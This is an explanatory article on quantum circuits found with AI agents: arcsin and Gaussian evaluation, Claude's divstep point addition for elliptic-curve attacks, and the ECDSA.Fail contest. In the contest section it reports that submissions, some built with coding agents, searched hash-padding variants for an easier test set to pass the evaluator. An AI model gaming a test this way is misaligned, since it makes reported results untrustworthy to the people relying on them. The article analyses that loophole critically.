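HHL, named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, solves a system of equations Ax = b by splitting b into components that the matrix A only stretches. If A stretches a component by a factor λ, the solution contains that component divided by λ. The algorithm first writes λ into a register. It then rotates an extra qubit by an angle θ that satisfies

$$\sin\theta = \frac{C}{\lambda}$$

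where C is a constant no larger than the smallest λ. If a measurement of the extra qubit gives 1, each component has been multiplied by C/λ, as required. For C = 1 and stretching factors of 1 and 4, the angles are 90 and 14.5 degrees.

The register holds many values of λ in superposition, so the circuit has to calculate θ = arcsin(C/λ) reversibly. An established method for functions such as arcsin divides the input range into pieces and approximates the function by a different polynomial on each. The circuit finds which piece contains the input, looks up that piece's coefficients in a table, and evaluates the polynomial with multiplications and additions. It then has to clear the coefficients and the intermediate products.

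Arcsin is awkward because its graph becomes vertical at 1, so the pieces there have to be very narrow. One way around this is a trigonometric identity:

$$\arcsin y=\frac{\pi}{2}-2\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{1-y}{2}}$$

For y = 0.98, the square root is 0.1, and arcsin is almost a straight line near that value. The circuit therefore needs fewer pieces, but it has to calculate a square root. Which version uses fewer resources depends on the accuracy required and on how efficiently the circuit calculates the root.

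Exact rewriting can't explore this choice, because two circuits that approximate arcsin equally well usually differ in their last few bits and so perform different operations.

### A Gaussian in fixed-point arithmetic

A fixed-point number has a set number of bits after the binary point. To calculate a Gaussian in this format, the circuit reads x from one register and writes an approximation of a function such as e^(−x²) into another. One use is loading a bell-shaped distribution into the amplitudes of a quantum state.

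The piecewise method still leaves the designer several choices. Suppose the result may be off by up to 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ and x lies between 0 and 4, beyond which the function is close enough to zero to ignore. If the pieces have equal width, standard error bounds give the number needed for each polynomial degree. The table assumes one Toffoli for each lookup-table entry and 576 for multiplying two 24-bit numbers. It leaves out additions, rounding errors and the gates that clear intermediate values.

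| Degree of polynomial | Pieces | Multiplications | Toffolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1 | 4,576 |
| 2 | 219 | 2 | 1,371 |
| 3 | 54 | 3 | 1,782 |
| 4 | 22 | 4 | 2,326 |

Degree 2 needs the fewest Toffolis here, less than a third as many as degree 1. Using shorter numbers reduces the count further. With 256 pieces, each piece is 1/64 wide, so the distance t from its left edge always starts with six zeros after the binary point. The polynomial is a + t(b + ct), and because t is so small, an error in b or c has little effect on the result. The two multiplications then need only about 12 and 17 bits, which takes roughly 430 Toffolis instead of 1,152. Including the table, the total is about 690.

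The circuit can also reuse qubits. Loading all three coefficients at once takes 72 qubits, at 24 bits each. The circuit could instead load c, use it, clear it, and load the next coefficient into the same 24 qubits. That saves 48 qubits but requires three table lookups instead of one. In the degree-2 row of the table, the Toffoli count would rise from 1,371 to 1,809, so the product of qubit count and Toffoli count would fall only if the circuit had fewer than about 198 qubits to begin with.

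Claude's reported 39-fold reduction combines the effects of all such choices, so their individual contributions can't be determined from it. The example shows how a circuit's resource requirements can fall several-fold without any new mathematics. A person could make the same choices by hand, but each one changes the best setting for the others, and a fast evaluator makes it practical to try many combinations.

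Khattar and colleagues describe a related saving for 1/√x, which simulations of electrons use to calculate the repulsion between two particles. In their benchmark, x can be as large as 3,133,452, so the result can begin with about 11 zeros after the binary point. A simple fixed-point circuit would need 35 bits after the point to give 24 significant bits for every input. The reference circuit first shifts x left, two bits at a time, until it lies between 1 and 4 on a fixed scale. The result then lies between 0.5 and 1, so it has no leading zeros and 24 bits are enough. The circuit undoes the shift at the end. The number of gates in a multiplication grows with the square of the length, so going from 35 to 24 bits cuts it by about half.

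### How much room the baselines left

A 39-fold reduction would mean more if experts had already spent years on the baseline, but DQI dates only from 2024, so nobody had worked on its decoder for long. Khattar and colleagues at Google Quantum AI write that every part of their reference version can be improved. The published decoder was still a serious design that stores shrinking polynomials and growing ones in the same registers, clears products by measurement, and has a multiplier that its designers tuned by hand to 51 Toffolis.

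Google's own runs with coding agents also found significant improvements on this decoder, 1/√x and a chemistry circuit. The researchers have so far published only digital fingerprints of these results, which will let others confirm that the circuits existed in October 2026. They also announced a public contest on the three circuits, with $150,000 in prizes, and plan to release their solutions when it ends. The contest's score for the decoder multiplies the Toffoli count by the square of the qubit count and adds a penalty for failures, so a circuit tuned for Claude's score might not do best there.

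The published baselines for numerical functions seem to have been weaker. Khattar and colleagues note that the earlier study behind their 1/√x circuit described the calculation only in enough detail to estimate the resources it would need. That estimate was one part of a much larger resource study on nuclear fusion, whose authors had little reason to perfect a single function.

The clearest evidence comes from arcsin. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to design an arcsin circuit for 25-bit inputs. The agents were restricted, as Claude was, to circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate. Their circuit had 4,152 T gates and 100 qubits, a product of about 415,000. For the best published design, a piecewise polynomial, that product was more than 108 million, at least 260 times as large. At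 four T gates per Toffoli, the agents' circuit needs about 1,040 Toffolis, fewer than two full multiplications of 25-bit numbers would take.

This shows that a published arcsin circuit could use hundreds of times more resources than necessary, although it is not directly comparable with Claude's HHL circuit because the specifications and baselines may differ. A 32-fold reduction on a related task therefore partly reflects how little attention such circuits had received.

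The same agents gained much less on a chemistry calculation for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. Shirobokov and colleagues report that the resources it needs fell by a factor of 2.5. Another chemistry result also suggests that some baselines in this field leave little room for improvement. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) examines rotations that account for 44 to 72 per cent of the Toffolis in a set of published chemistry circuits. For an angle with b bits, the published rotation uses 2b Toffolis, and the improved versions use 2b − 4 or 2b − 5. With 16-bit angles, the count falls from 32 to 28 or 27, a saving of at most 16 per cent. The paper proposes a search like Claude's on the full circuit, but this had not yet been run.

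Differences in accuracy or in counting are too small to account for the largest reductions. The new arcsin circuit needs fewer resources than the published one even though it is more accurate, with an error of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ compared with about 10⁻⁶. Three extra bits of accuracy add only about 30 per cent to the resources needed for a multiplication of this size. For the decoder, Khattar and colleagues' version has 10 per cent more Toffolis than the published one, mainly because its multiplier is less efficient. Measured against their version, Claude's reduction in Toffolis would be a factor of 13 instead of 12. Where the gain was only 10 or 20 per cent, such differences could determine whether there was any improvement.

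## Division modulo a prime: the eighth task

The eighth task was to add two points on an elliptic curve. Shor's algorithm, the main quantum threat to public-key cryptography, repeats this operation when used to break an elliptic-curve key. According to Antipov, most of the addition's resources go into modular inversion, which is finding a reciprocal modulo a prime. Gu and colleagues report a new way to make inversion reversible, with a better trade-off between the number of Toffoli gates and the number of qubits.

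### Why adding points requires division

Arithmetic modulo 7 keeps only the remainder after division by 7. Since 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1, the inverse of 3 is 5, and dividing by 3 means multiplying by 5. Every number from 1 to 6 has an inverse because 7 is prime.

An elliptic curve modulo 7 is a set of points whose coordinates satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2. The points (0, 3) and (3, 1) both lie on this curve. To add them, we draw a line through them, find the third point where the line meets the curve, and change the sign of its y coordinate. The slope of the line requires a division:

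$$\lambda=\frac{1-3}{3-0}=\frac{-2}{3}=5\times 5=25=4 \pmod 7$$

$$x=\lambda^2-0-3=13=6,\qquad y=\lambda(0-6)-3=-27=1 \pmod 7$$

The sum is (6, 1), which is also on the curve, because 6³ + 2 = 218 leaves a remainder of 1.

Curves in practical use have primes of about 256 bits. A private key is a secret number k, and the public key is a fixed starting point added to itself k times. Shor's algorithm recovers k by adding known points, with two 256-bit numbers in superposition selecting which points to add. If the circuit handles those 512 bits in groups of 16, it needs 32 point additions.

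An ordinary computer can avoid most divisions by storing coordinates as fractions and dividing once at the end. The same point can then appear in several forms, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. This causes trouble in a quantum circuit, because two branches that reach the same point in different forms don't interfere.

The circuit has to divide twice for each addition. After the new point replaces one of the old ones, the slope is still in scratch qubits that have to be cleared, which the circuit can do by calculating the slope again from the new point. In the example, the line also passes through (6, −1), so the slope is (−1 − 1)/(6 − 3), which is again 4.

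### What Euclid's algorithm leaves behind

The classical way to find an inverse is Euclid's algorithm, which divides one number by the other and keeps the remainder. For 7 and 3, one division is enough. It gives 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, so −2 × 3 equals 1 modulo 7, and the inverse of 3 is −2, which is the same as 5 modulo 7. Larger numbers take many divisions, and a quantum circuit has to run enough rounds for every input it supports.

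The second difficulty is that the steps lose information. Suppose a circuit replaces long division with repeated subtraction, so that each step subtracts the smaller number in a pair from the larger and puts the new pair in descending order. Both (7, 3) and (7, 4) become (4, 3), so the original pair can't be recovered from (4, 3) alone. To stay reversible, the circuit has to store an extra bit at each step to record which case occurred.

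It also has to erase these bits before the end, because leftover values would weaken the interference. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) makes this point about the related attack on RSA encryption.

Designs that save qubits can require many more gates. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) describes an inversion circuit with four controlled shifts, which move the bits of a number to new positions. For n-bit numbers, these shifts add 16cn² Toffolis over the whole inversion, where c is a constant related to the number of rounds. With n = 256 and c = 1, they add more than a million Toffolis, nearly as many as one modular multiplication in the same design, which takes about 17n², or 1.1 million.

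### Divsteps, by hand

In 2019, Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published a different inversion algorithm for ordinary computers. They wanted it to take the same time on every input, so that an attacker couldn't learn anything about a secret key by timing the computation. libsecp256k1, a cryptography library that Bitcoin software uses, bases its modular inversion on their method.

The algorithm repeats one small operation, the divstep, on three numbers. At the start, f is the prime, g is the number to invert and δ is a counter set to 1. A divstep changes them as follows:

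$$(\delta,f,g)\rightarrow\begin{cases}(1-\delta,\; g,\; (g-f)/2) & \text{if } \delta>0 \text{ and } g \text{ is odd}\\ (1+\delta,\; f,\; (g+f)/2) & \text{if } \delta\le 0 \text{ and } g \text{ is odd}\\ (1+\delta,\; f,\; g/2) & \text{if } g \text{ is even}\end{cases}$$

The number f is always odd, so the halving gives a whole number. After enough rounds, g is 0 and f is 1 or −1.

To get the inverse of 3 modulo 7, the algorithm also keeps two multipliers, d and e, for which f = 3d and g = 3e modulo 7. It applies the same additions, subtractions and halvings to them as to f and g. Halving modulo 7 means multiplying by 4, because 2 × 4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

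| Round | Branch | δ | f | g | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | g odd, δ positive | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | g even | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | g odd, δ positive | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | g even | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | g odd, δ positive | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last row gives −1 = 3 × 2 modulo 7. Changing both signs gives 1 = 3 × (−2), so the inverse of 3 is −2, which is 5 modulo 7.

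Divsteps suit a quantum circuit for two reasons. First, the choice of branch depends only on the last bit of g and the sign of a small counter, which avoids the roughly 256 Toffolis needed each time an algorithm compares two 256-bit numbers. Second, extra rounds are harmless, because once g is 0 it stays 0 and f no longer changes. Every branch of the superposition can therefore run for the same number of rounds, even if some finish early.

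Nevertheless, Gu and colleagues describe divsteps as previously impractical for reversible integer arithmetic. The problem is again the lost information. After round 1 in the table, the circuit holds δ = 0, f = 3 and g = −2. Three different states lead there:

| δ before | f before | g before | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | g odd, δ positive |
| −1 | 3 | −7 | g odd, δ not positive |
| −1 | 3 | −4 | g even |

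A circuit that runs backwards from these three values alone can't tell which row is right.

### Recording the choices and replaying them

One solution is to store the whole history by recording whether g was odd in each round. This is enough because δ always starts at the same value, so the record determines all its later values. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) takes its name from this approach, which Long and colleagues credit to earlier work by Khattar and others on Euclid's algorithm.

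Applied to divsteps, this method would first run the rounds on f and g alone and record the choices. At the end, f and g hold almost no information, so most of their qubits are free for other work. The circuit would then replay these choices on d and e. If e starts at 5 instead of 1, the five rounds in the example end with d = 3. Changing the sign gives 4, which is 5/3 modulo 7, the slope from the point addition. The replay therefore does the whole division, without a separate multiplication. Finally, the circuit would run the first part backwards to erase the record and restore the original number.

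The disadvantage is the space that the record takes up. At one bit per round, the 533 rounds in Claude's circuit would fill 533 qubits. During the replay, d and e need another 256 qubits each, for a total of 1,045. Claude's circuit for the complete point addition peaks at 935 qubits, so it can't be holding a full record of this kind alongside two full-length numbers.

### Working out the past from the present

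Claude's architecture stores only part of the record and computes the rest from the numbers still in the circuit. In principle, those numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole record. After round 3 in the example, f is −1 and d is 2, so the original number x must satisfy 2x = −1 modulo 7. The only solution is x = 3, which determines every branch the algorithm took. But solving this equation is itself a modular division, the operation the circuit is meant to perform, so a useful rule has to identify the last branch with far fewer gates.

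If δ is 2 or more after a round, g must have been even, because an odd g would have changed a positive δ to 0 or less and raised a δ of 0 or less to at most 1. The circuit then needs no record of the branch. When δ is lower, more than one earlier state is possible, as in the table of three, and the circuit has to work out the branch from the other numbers.

Antipov describes how Claude found a general method. Claude's first rules for recovering the branches worked only on small examples. It then used algebra to derive new relations between the numbers and obtained a formula for the earlier steps. It tested the formula numerically and wrote a formal proof. The search for the point-addition circuit took 53 hours.

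This sequence is quite different from editing a circuit and keeping whatever improves the score. A program that can only adjust a rule can't get further if the rule works only on small examples, whereas Claude could analyze why it failed and look for a better one mathematically. It isn't clear, though, whether Claude changed its approach after one of the researchers' occasional requests for a wider search.

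John Proos and Christof Zalka had already used the general idea of recovering a past choice in 2003, in a quantum version of Euclid's algorithm. After the division 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, the numbers left are 3 and 1, which are 1 × 3 and −2 × 3 modulo 7. Dividing the second multiplier by the first and ignoring the sign gives back the quotient, 2, so the circuit can erase it without keeping a record. There was no such rule for divsteps, whose choices depend on the last bit of a number instead of its size.

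According to 林, Claude's circuit recovers the branches that take few gates to recover and records the others, using a qubit for each. Changing which branches it recovers changes the number of gates and qubits, so the architecture yields a family of circuits.

### Stopping after 533 rounds

The circuit runs 533 rounds, although some inputs need more. Each round removes roughly one bit from f and g together. For a 256-bit prime, f and g start with up to 512 bits in total, so a typical input needs slightly more than 512 rounds. In the small example, 7 and 3 have five bits in total, and the algorithm took five rounds.

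Every input provably finishes within 590 rounds. This is also the known limit for a variant of Bernstein and Yang's algorithm that starts δ at 1/2 instead of 1, which goes through the same branches on 7 and 3. Stopping at 533 saves 57 rounds, or about 10 per cent. The circuit can fail on the few inputs that aren't finished by then, and those failures count towards the 20 that the evaluator allows in 100,000 trials.

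To choose how many rounds to run, a designer needs to know how quickly the number of unfinished inputs falls as the rounds increase. This is easy to measure by running divsteps with random inputs on an ordinary computer.

### What the Lean proof covers

Claude wrote its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. 林 reports that the proof's documentation lists two kinds of results:

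- the upper limit of 590 rounds
- the mathematics of branch recovery, which says that the formula gives the branch that the algorithm actually took

According to the same documentation, the proof doesn't cover the complete quantum circuit or its resource counts. Lean has therefore confirmed the mathematical idea, but a programming mistake could still put a gate on the wrong qubit or leave an ancilla uncleared. The random tests of the circuit are meant to catch such mistakes.

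The theorem about 590 rounds also doesn't guarantee that a circuit with only 533 rounds will work. It implies that 590 rounds are enough for every input, but it doesn't limit how many inputs need more than 533. The evidence that few enough inputs do comes from sampling.

The proof is still valuable because it rules out rare exceptions to the recovery formula that random trials could miss. The tests are then needed only to find errors in how the program turns the formula into gates.

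### Seventeen times fewer gates than which circuit?

The title of Antipov's article says that Claude cut the cost of breaking cryptography by a factor of 17. The article itself specifies that one version of the circuit needs 12 per cent more qubits and 17 times fewer gates than the most compact earlier design.

The 12 per cent difference in qubits shows which circuits are being compared. Long and colleagues give 835 qubits for a recent design by Luo and colleagues, and Claude's 935 is 12 per cent more. Multiplying Claude's Toffoli count by 17 gives 68 million, close to the roughly 70 million for Luo's design.

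Other designers balanced Toffoli and qubit counts differently. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presents an open design with about 1.9 million Toffolis and 1,446 qubits. Google hasn't released its circuit, which has similar counts, but it published a zero-knowledge proof that lets others verify that a circuit with the stated properties exists without seeing it. Long and colleagues give the cost product of Google's circuit as 2.993 billion, which corresponds to 2.1 million Toffolis and 1,425 qubits.

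| Design | Toffolis | Qubits | Cost product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | about 70 million | 835 | about 58 billion |
| Claude, 935-qubit version | 4,006,673 | 935 | 3.75 billion |
| Google, unreleased | about 2.1 million | 1,425 | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher | about 1.9 million | 1,446 | about 2.75 billion |

The factor of 17 holds only against Luo's design, which uses a very large number of gates to save qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a complete attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 58 million Toffolis and 1,462 qubits. A single point addition in Luo's design uses more Toffolis than that whole attack.

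Claude's 935-qubit circuit has 35 per cent fewer qubits than Schrottenloher's but more than twice as many Toffolis. The product of its qubit and Toffoli counts is 36 per cent higher than Schrottenloher's and 25 per cent higher than Google's. The search with Claude aimed to minimize this product, so the circuit is worse than both older designs by the search's own measure. Other circuits in the family may do better. 林 notes that the designs listed in the published task files for point addition have different trade-offs, so the files don't give one overall baseline or factor of improvement.

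The ranking depends on how heavily qubits are weighted relative to Toffoli gates. Google's public contest for the optimization decoder scores circuits by multiplying the Toffoli count by the square of the qubit count. By that score, Claude's circuit would be about 12 per cent better than Schrottenloher's. On a machine with only 1,000 logical qubits, Schrottenloher's and Google's circuits wouldn't fit, while Luo's would fit but need 17 times as many Toffolis as Claude's. Pappalardo and colleagues likewise conclude that no single algorithm for this attack is best in both space and time.

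Even the 36 per cent is approximate. Long and colleagues caution that point-addition circuits differ in what they take as input, how often they may fail and how their designers count gates. These differences could change a 36 per cent gap considerably, though they can't account for a factor of 17.

### Seven improvements or eight?

Gu and colleagues claim lower Toffoli and qubit counts for only seven of the eight circuits, and for the eighth a new architecture that improves the trade-off. Anthropic writes in its summary of the project that the researchers gave Claude specifications for eight circuits and that it "found designs that improve on the best published circuits", which a reader could easily take to mean all eight.

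The two statements are compatible if a circuit counts as an improvement whenever no earlier circuit has both fewer qubits and fewer Toffolis. Claude's 935-qubit circuit passes that test against the other three designs in the table, each of which has more qubits or more Toffolis. It is less clear whether the circuit passes against everything public at the time. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described an 893-qubit circuit from the open contest one day before Gu and colleagues posted their paper. That circuit has fewer qubits than Claude's and, because it stays within Google's published Toffoli limit, fewer Toffolis as well. However, the contest made the task easier by supplying one of the two points as ordinary data.

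## An open contest between people and coding agents on the same operation

Long and colleagues studied ECDSA.Fail, a public contest on point addition, the operation in Claude's eighth task. Eigen Labs, a blockchain software company, opened the contest to anyone on 30 May 2026. It used secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures. In about eight weeks, more than 100 people and their coding agents produced over 400 accepted submissions. The agents were general ones, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with no special training for the task.

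The contest grew out of Google's unreleased circuit for the same operation. Google had published a simulator and a test program with its zero-knowledge proof, and the organizers built the leaderboard around them. According to Khattar and colleagues, most participants had no background in quantum computing.

### From an idea to an accepted circuit

A typical submission went through these steps:

1. A participant copied a circuit from the public repository. It didn't have to be the current best, because a weaker design sometimes left more room for improvement.
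2. An agent changed the program that generates the circuit and tried it on small cases. It sorted any failures into wrong outputs, uncleared ancillas and stray phases, which helped it find the faulty part.
3. The evaluator calculated a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the finished circuit and used it to choose 9,024 test inputs. The circuit had to pass all three checks on every input.
4. If the circuit improved the record, the leaderboard published its source code and score, with the names of the participant and the AI model.
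5. Other participants copied the improvement into their own circuits. Some had agents that compared each new submission with the previous one and summarized the changes.

By 26 July the server had received 826 entries, of which it accepted 412.

The hash prevents participants from fitting a circuit to test inputs they already know, but it leaves a loophole. Flipping a qubit twice does nothing to the calculation, yet it changes the hash and therefore the test inputs. Participants could add 48 of these harmless pairs, each on either of two qubits, which gave them 2⁴⁸ possible test sets for the same circuit. If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of all inputs, the chance that a test set contains no failures is

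$$(1-\varepsilon)^{9024}$$

The best circuit on 26 July failed on 0.192 per cent of 100,000 independent inputs, so it would pass only about one test set in 34 million, a number that a computer can search. By the same formula, 2⁴⁸ test sets are enough to find one that a circuit with a failure rate of up to about 0.37 per cent would pass, but far too few for a rate of 1 per cent. Google's follow-up contest prevents such a search by mixing a secret number into the hash.

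### From 10.75 billion to 1.259 billion

The table shows the main steps in the contest's score, which is the cost product, and in a separate competition for the fewest qubits.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffolis | Cost product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting circuit | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
| Best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.496 billion |
| Best score after that | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.259 billion |
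| Low-qubit circuit | 980 | 28,847,321 | 28.3 billion |
| Low-qubit circuit | 948 | 54,781,961 | 51.9 billion |
| Fewest qubits on 26 July | 825 | 489,161,900 | 404 billion |

The score on 26 July was half that of Google's circuit. A later low-qubit circuit used 813 qubits, but Long and colleagues do not give its Toffoli count.

The main score improved in bursts. Participants first fit the starting circuit's inversion method into about 2,002 qubits. They then reached 1,168 by switching to the record-and-replay method, which stores the decisions of Euclid's algorithm and reuses them later. At that stage, the coordinates of one of the points were taking up qubits when qubit use peaked. A redesigned circuit loaded them only when fewer qubits were in use, which made the later savings possible.

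The low-qubit circuits use a version of Euclid's algorithm with long division. Its remainders get shorter as its multipliers get longer, so both can share two registers of 259 qubits each. The 825-qubit circuit adds 257 qubits for a coordinate, 37 for bookkeeping and 13 for temporary work. Moving and aligning the numbers in the shared registers takes many extra gates. When participants began sharing registers this way, the qubit count fell from 947 to 851, but the Toffoli count rose from 62 million to 464 million.

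### Shorter records and steps without comparisons

The basic version of record-and-replay works on two shrinking numbers. To find the inverse of 5 modulo 13, it starts with the pair (13, 5). If the second number is odd, the circuit swaps the pair if necessary to put the smaller number first, and subtracts the first from the second. It then halves the second number:

$$(13,5)\to(5,4)\to(5,2)\to(5,1)\to(1,2)\to(1,1)\to(1,0)$$

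A technique called Jump-2 shortens the record by combining two halvings, so (13, 5) can go straight to (5, 2). Each step now has three yes-or-no decisions: whether to halve again, whether to subtract and whether to swap. Only five of the eight combinations can occur, partly because the circuit never swaps without subtracting. Three steps therefore have 5³ = 125 possible records, which fit into seven qubits instead of nine. The full record of 261 steps takes 609 qubits instead of 783.

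Jump-2 still has to compare two long numbers and swap them in some branches, which takes many Toffolis. The circuit with the 1.259 billion score avoids both operations. Its method, called ping-pong, keeps both numbers odd and changes them in turn. If both leave the same remainder when divided by 4, the circuit replaces the number whose turn it is with half their sum, and otherwise with half their difference. The choice depends on only one bit of each number.

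The following table shows how to find the inverse of 5 modulo 13 this way. Each number equals its multiplier times 5, modulo 13. Halving a multiplier modulo 13 means multiplying it by 7.

| Round | Changes | Operation | Numbers | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 13, 5 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | second | add | 13, 9 | 0, 7 |
| 2 | first | add | 11, 9 | 10, 7 |
| 3 | second | subtract | 11, −1 | 10, 5 |
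| 4 | first | add | 5, −1 | 1, 5 |
| 5 | second | subtract | 5, −3 | 1, 2 |
| 6 | first | add | 1, −3 | 8, 2 |
| 7 | second | add | 1, −1 | 8, 5 |

The first number is now 1 and its multiplier is 8, so the inverse of 5 is 8. In each round, the circuit has to record only whether it added or subtracted. Real circuits calculate the multipliers afterwards by replaying that record.

The contest circuit runs 704 rounds, so its record is longer than Jump-2's. It uses 171 more qubits than the circuit it replaced but 26 per cent fewer Toffolis, which lowers the product of the two counts by 15 per cent. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, a follow-up by the contest team in September, attributes 58 per cent of the gate savings over Jump-2 to simpler steps on the two shrinking numbers and 37 per cent to simpler replay.

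Claude's circuit uses divsteps, a method that also avoids comparing long numbers but sometimes swaps them. For the September study, the contest team built a plain reversible version of divsteps that records every decision. It needed 3,300 qubits and 7.5 million Toffolis for only part of the point addition. The team listed an optimized version among the main open tasks. A month later, Gu and colleagues reported Claude's divstep circuit, which does the whole point addition with less than a third of the qubits and about half the Toffolis.

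### Rare failures in the ping-pong circuit

Ping-pong always finishes, but the proven limit for 256-bit numbers is 197,376 rounds. In a test with ten million random numbers, it took 622 rounds on average and 743 at most. The contest circuit has 704 rounds, which was too few for 1,535 of the numbers tested.

The contest team first increased the number of rounds to 736 and widened some of the arithmetic. The revised circuit passed all 100,000 fresh test inputs, whereas the original ping-pong circuit failed on 39. But the team also found faults by testing pairs of points with different x coordinates and the same y coordinate, where the line between them has a slope of zero. On such inputs, both versions gave the right coordinates but sometimes the wrong phase. Random tests would almost never include such a pair.

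A further repair, with 768 rounds, fixed the known zero-slope failures and passed 100,000 fresh inputs. It still fails on other special inputs, such as 3, which takes 1,135 rounds to invert.

These exceptions could matter because Shor's algorithm doesn't feed random points into every addition. If a 16-bit table supplies the starting point, the next addition can receive only 65,536 of about 2²⁵⁶ possible points. A failure rate measured on random points may be wrong for that addition, and this applies to Claude's circuit too.

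### Claude's circuit beside the contest's

The table compares the main contest circuits with Claude's. The "with lookup" versions can select one of the points from a lookup table while the selection is in superposition, which an efficient version of Shor's algorithm requires.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffolis | Cost product | Failures in 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's best on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion | 192 |
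| Same circuit, with lookup | 1,162 | 1.52 million | 1.77 billion | 215 |
| Ping-pong, with lookup | 1,338 | 1.13 million | 1.51 billion | 39 |
| Ping-pong, 736 rounds, with lookup | 1,392 | 1.25 million | 1.74 billion | 0 |
| Ping-pong, repaired, with lookup | 1,419 | 1.36 million | 1.93 billion | 0 |
| Claude's 935-qubit version | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.75 billion | 20 allowed |

The lookup versions show that the contest circuits gain a fairly small advantage from receiving one point as ordinary data. These versions load the selected coordinates only when needed, which adds 11 to 17 qubits instead of the 512 that a whole point would occupy. For the best July circuit, the lookup adds about 17 per cent to the Toffoli count. Claude's circuit can't hold two complete points in qubits either, because their four 256-bit coordinates would fill 1,024 qubits.

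The error allowance affects the ranking more. The best July circuit would almost certainly fail the test that Claude's circuit had to pass, and the original ping-pong circuit probably would too. An attack with Shor's algorithm needs about 28 point additions, because shortcuts at the beginning and end remove four of the 32. At a failure rate of 0.192 per cent per addition, the failures would add up to about 5 per cent, compared with less than 0.6 per cent at the limit for Claude's circuit.

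The contest also has an unusual way of counting Toffolis. It uses the average number that run, since some run only if an earlier measurement or an ordinary input bit has a particular value. Counting every Toffoli in the 736-round lookup circuit raises its total from 1.25 to 1.35 million and its cost product to 1.88 billion, which is still half of Claude's. The contest circuit therefore has a clear lead on the cost product, even with this less favourable count and a stricter error requirement.

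Claude's circuit compares better if qubits are scarce. On 26 July, the contest had no circuit between 1,133 qubits with 1.46 million Toffolis and 980 qubits with 28.8 million. Long and colleagues suspected that an undiscovered design might fill this gap. Claude's circuit fills it, using fewer qubits than the 980-qubit circuit and about one seventh of its Toffolis. However, by the time Gu and colleagues posted their paper, the contest had also filled the gap with the 893-qubit circuit that Ivezic described.

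Gu and colleagues don't mention the contest in their abstract or name a baseline for point addition. The contest doesn't contradict their claim about the other seven tasks, but it matters for Anthropic's broader reference to "the best published circuits". The contest's source code was public throughout, and a circuit with a much lower cost product had been available since July. Khattar and colleagues at Google credit the contest with cutting Toffoli counts roughly in half, which suggests that researchers in the field take its results seriously as a baseline. Claude's point-addition circuit was a new design with a useful trade-off, but it didn't have the best score if "published" includes the contest's circuits.

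### What people did and what agents did

Long and colleagues concluded that people mostly chose the direction and agents did most of the building and testing. People decided whether to save qubits or gates, supplied ideas from the literature and noticed when a search had stalled. They sometimes told an agent to rebuild a whole component even though this made the score worse at first. Agents wrote code, diagnosed failures and tried many small changes.

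To find out what these changes were, the team examined the source code of 400 accepted submissions up to 18 July and assigned each to one main category:

| Main change | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Removing unnecessary gates or narrowing arithmetic | 244 |
| Reusing qubits or freeing them sooner | 50 |
| Clearing values by measurement | 22 |
| Using values known in advance | 19 |
| Searching for an easier test set | 19 |
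| Simpler or combined operations, or work in blocks | 34 |
| Shorter records | 7 |
| A different algorithm | 2 |
| No material change | 3 |

Most accepted submissions were small refinements, but a few of the rare structural changes had much larger effects. The categories don't show how much of the total saving came from agents, because a person may have suggested a change that an agent wrote.

The agents appear to have depended on human research for the record-and-replay method, which Khattar and others introduced in 2025 for a different quantum algorithm. The contest's records show no agent independently applying it to point addition. Submissions using it appeared only after Schrottenloher published a detailed adaptation in early June. Agents then quickly built and improved their own versions. This isn't strong evidence that agents couldn't have made the connection, because at that point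 the contest had been running for only a few days and had few participants.

Ping-pong is the best example of agents contributing to a new structure. The workflow that produced it combined the record-and-replay method with an older technique that uses the last bits of two numbers to choose between adding and subtracting them. Both were known, but alternating between the two numbers in a fixed pattern was a new way to organize them in a quantum circuit. Long and colleagues call such techniques "agent-identified", which doesn't imply that the agent invented them or worked alone.

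The team traced techniques to earlier papers and code to separate inventions from rediscoveries. They kept the 882 changes made before the public contest separate from those made during it, because most of the techniques had first appeared in those 882 changes. Submission titles were often misleading, so the team compared the code. About half of the submissions they checked combined a change to the circuit with a search for a new test set. To tell a real improvement from a luckier test set, they removed the harmless padding before comparing circuits.

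This history can't show how well people would have done without agents, because participants chose their own tools and budgets, many failed attempts remained private, and no group worked without AI for comparison. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* states that the record "does not isolate an agent advantage".

One participant trained a smaller model on successful circuit pieces that the evaluator had helped find, an approach closer to a specialized optimizer. Progress stalled, and neither a larger model nor reinforcement learning solved the problem. Long and colleagues suggest that the ability to run tools and learn from test results may matter more for this task than training a model to imitate a fixed procedure. A single attempt is weak evidence for that, but the successful contest entries and Claude's search both relied on running code and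 responding to the results.

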